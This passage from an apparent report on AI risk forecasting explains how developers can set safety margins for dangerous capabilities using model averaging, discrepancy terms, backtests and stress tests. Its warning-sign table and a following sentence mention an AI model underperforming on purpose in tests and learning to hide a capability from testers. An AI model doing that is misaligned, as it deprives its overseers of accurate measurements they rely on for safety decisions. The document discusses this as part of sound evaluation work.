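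The same forecasters gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from Medium to High, and OpenAI did raise it. According to Epoch AI, many forecasters rightly doubted that AI would devise novel threats, but they underestimated its ability to give meaningful help to people with basic training, which is also enough to reach the High level. One event can't prove a 30% forecast wrong, and OpenAI's first High classification for biology was a precaution. Still, the forecasts for hacking and weapons were both too low, so it would be unwise to assume that forecast errors in these areas will cancel out.

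### Weighting alternative models

A developer can reduce its dependence on one predictive model by using several. It gives each model a weight w, the probability that this model is the right one, and averages their results:

P(Y > T) = w1 × P1 + w2 × P2 + …

Suppose the developer in the running example gives 10% weight to a model in which horizons double every two months instead of every four, with the same relative spread. That is faster than any of METR's published trends. But AISI's estimate nearly halved in three months, so another halving isn't far-fetched. The faster model alone gives an exceedance probability of 32%, and the combined figure is

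0.9 × 3.7% + 0.1 × 32% = 6.5%

Half of that comes from a predictive model the developer considers nine times less likely than the other. The action line for a 5% limit falls from 8.5 hours to about 7.5, so the AI model measured at 8 hours no longer passes. Even a 5% weight on the less likely predictive model would have put the AI model over the limit.

Adding models can also shrink the margin. If the developer instead gives 30% weight to a plateau, with no growth before the next test, the exceedance probability falls from 3.7% to 2.6%. Good evidence for a plateau may justify this, but a developer could also easily add the model just to get a smaller margin. An independent reviewer should therefore check which models are included and how much weight each one has.

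*Bayesian model averaging* updates the weights after each new result by multiplying each model's weight by the probability of that result under the model, then rescaling the weights to sum to one. Suppose the measured 8 hours was up from 3.2 hours three months earlier, a rise of 1.32 doublings, and the error in measured growth has a standard deviation of 0.4 doublings. The four-month model predicted 0.75 doublings and the two-month model predicted 1.5, so the result was about 2.5 times as likely under the two-month model. That model's weight rises from 10% to 22%, and the exceedance probability rises to about 10%.

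*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed this kind of modelling. A consensus was emerging that the field will need several models, and that disagreement between them is useful because it shows which assumptions matter most. The paper points out that Bayesian model averaging gives well-calibrated weather forecasts. But weather forecasters can check their predictions every day, while an AI developer gets only a few new results a year. If the models make the same predictions for everything observed so far, as METR's exponential and the two-part S-curve nearly did until mid-2026, the weights on the models stay close to whatever the analyst first chose.

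### Allowing for errors nobody has modelled

Averaging covers only the models on the list. To allow for other errors, the analyst can add a *discrepancy term*, δ, to the output:

Y = f(X) + δ

The distribution of δ should reflect how far similar forecasts have missed in the past. For example, AISI's revision of the doubling time from 8 to 4.7 months changes the expected growth over three months by 0.26 doublings. If δ has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.26, the exceedance probability in the running example rises from 3.7% to about 5%. A standard deviation of 0.5 raises it to 8.6% and lowers the action line to 6.9 hours.

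Giving δ a mean of zero assumes that forecasts are as likely to be too high as too low. If they have mostly been too low, δ should have a positive mean. Shifting every draw up by 0.26 doublings, with no extra spread, gives 8.8%, so the direction of past errors matters more here than their spread.

The discrepancy should also grow with the length of the forecast, since AISI's revision amounts to about a full doubling over a year. And it shouldn't repeat an allowance already made in the inputs, such as widening the distribution for D because trends sometimes break.

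When nobody can defend a set of weights or a distribution for δ, the analyst can use a *probability box*, which requires neither. The analyst draws two cumulative probability curves for Y that enclose all the curves the plausible models produce. These give lower and upper bounds on the probability of exceeding any given level, with no assumption about where between them the probability lies.

If the median doubling time could be anything from two to eight months, the exceedance probability lies between 0.6% and 32%. Treating all values in that range as equally likely would give a single probability between those bounds, but there is no evidence for that assumption. A cautious developer would use the upper bound, which puts the action line at 4.6 hours. Each additional input given only as a range widens the bounds, so probability boxes are best kept for the one or two assumptions to which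 nobody can assign probabilities.

| Treatment of structural error | Exceedance probability at 8 hours | Action line for a 5% limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7% | 8.5 hours |
| 10% weight on a two-month doubling time | 6.5% | 7.5 hours |
| Discrepancy term, mean 0, s.d. 0.5 | 8.6% | 6.9 hours |
| Median doubling time anywhere from 2 to 8 months | 0.6% to 32% | 4.6 to 11.3 hours |

### Backtests and stress tests

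A developer can *backtest* a predictive model by fitting it to the results available at some earlier date, forecasting the results that came next, and checking whether they fell inside the predicted intervals. For a safety margin, the important measure is how often results exceeded the predicted 95th percentile. If the percentiles are right, this should happen about once in 20 forecasts. If the errors are also independent, the chance of it happening four or more times is only 1.6%.

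Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. If the forecast 95th percentile is really the 85th, results will exceed it three times as often as they should, but there is still a 65% chance of three or fewer exceedances in 20 forecasts. Twenty independent forecasts are also hard to get, because quarterly testing takes five years to produce them and a single break in the trend can cause several exceedances in a row. The analyst must also choose the form of the model without using the later results, or the model will look more accurate than it is.

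Risk models for catastrophes have no past outcomes to test against, so Jackson and colleagues suggest validating parts of them. For example, analysts could use a model to estimate how much AI helps novice hackers, then compare that estimate with the result of a controlled trial before adding the trial's data to the model. They could also check whether the ranking of the most important inputs stays the same when different experts supply the estimates. A stable ranking shows that the model is coherent, but the model could still be wrong.

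*Stress tests* don't need probabilities at all. The developer asks what would have to be true for a model measured at 8 hours to reach 40 hours by the next test. Each row of this table changes one thing and leaves the rest of the running example at its central values:

| What would have to be true | Comparison |
|---|---|
| The true horizon today is 16.8 hours | METR's interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max reached 2.2 times the central estimate |
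| Better elicitation triples the horizon | A larger token budget increased horizons on AISI's hacking tasks sevenfold |
| Horizons double every seven weeks | METR's fastest published doubling time is 89 days |
| A breakthrough doubles the horizon, on top of normal growth | The formula has no term for this |

The elicitation row is the most worrying because AISI has already measured a larger effect. Elicitation accounted for only 18% of the variance in the sensitivity analysis, but that analysis used a distribution that made a factor of three almost impossible.

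### Do the numbers give false confidence?

Some people think calculations like these do more harm than good. Participants in the workshop doubted that complex risk models were worthwhile with so little data. Jackson and colleagues warn that fine detail can give "a false sense of accuracy" when the results depend heavily on poorly grounded assumptions. Increasing a model's inputs from five to ten raises the number of pairs that might be correlated from ten to 45.

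Jackson and colleagues also warn that many risk models may give only a lower bound on risk, because they leave out scenarios that nobody thought of or had time to model. A lower bound can help a developer compare safeguards, but it is much less useful for showing that an AI model is safe.

Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) raise the more basic objection that a dangerous capability may arrive at the same time as its warning signs, in which case no margin helps.

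These criticisms are largely correct, but they apply equally to margins without numbers. A developer that decides a model is "comfortably below" a threshold has also made assumptions about elicitation, growth and the test, but nobody can check them because the developer hasn't written them down. In the running example, a seemingly cautious six-fold buffer in effective compute left a 57% chance of exceeding the threshold, which became clear only after working through the numbers.

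Other critics at MIRI want more numbers. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer think AI development is far more dangerous than the companies admit, and that safety frameworks imply unreasonable confidence when they give no probabilities. They want developers to put a number on their uncertainty, such as a 5% chance of catastrophe through unanticipated routes. They argue that even a rough guess is useful because a 20% risk calls for very different decisions from a 0.2% risk. They expect most companies' figures to look poorly justified, which is part of why they want them published.

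The workshop's concern about false accuracy is still a good reason to limit what a calculated probability can justify. If a crude model gives a 30% chance that an AI model is over the threshold, the developer should take it seriously, but a result of 0.1% deserves much less trust. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the formula is badly wrong, and a 20% chance that the AI model is over the threshold if it is. That possibility alone contributes 1%, ten times the calculated figure. A developer should therefore publish the range from its alternative models next to the main estimate, and shouldn't relax its safeguards because a single formula gives a very small probability.

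### When to stop computing

For each assumption in its predictive model, a developer can write down in advance what would show that the assumption has failed. Participants in the workshop favoured tracking assumptions in this way and updating models when the evidence changes, not just on fixed dates. For the running example, the list might be:

| Assumption | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Growth is steady | Two results in a row above the predicted 95th percentile |
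| The test has enough hard tasks | The model passes most of the longest tasks |
| The horizon tracks the dangerous ability | Performance on real projects jumps while the horizon hardly moves |
| The model tries its best in tests | It does much better in ordinary use, or after light fine-tuning, than in the test |

If the forecasts were right and their errors independent, two such results in a row would happen by chance only one time in 400. The other signs require more judgement. Collman and colleagues warn that testers may have only a narrow window to detect a capability before a model learns to hide it, so the absence of the last sign isn't strong evidence of honest effort.

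When a warning sign appears, the developer should try to repair the predictive model, for instance by adding longer tasks or refitting the trend. The developer has no valid safety margin until it finishes the repair. If it has to decide on release or further training before then, it should act as if the AI model had reached the threshold. METR's draft framework requires this when time horizons stop predicting autonomous ability.

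A developer should also stop calculating when plausible models lead to different decisions about whether to act and no available test can settle the question in time. At 8 hours in the running example, the four-month model gives 3.7% and the two-month model gives 32%. Waiting a month for another test wouldn't help much, because the models' predictions for growth over that month, 0.25 and 0.5 doublings, differ by less than the 0.4-doubling error in measured growth. The developer should act now unless it has good evidence for giving the two-month model a weight of less than about 5%.

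The developer could remove the safeguards once it has a test with enough hard tasks and a predictive model that has passed a backtest, if the new calculation puts the AI model below the action line. It should write down these conditions, along with the warning signs, before it sees the results. Otherwise the people deciding whether a warning sign has appeared may also be trying to meet a release date.
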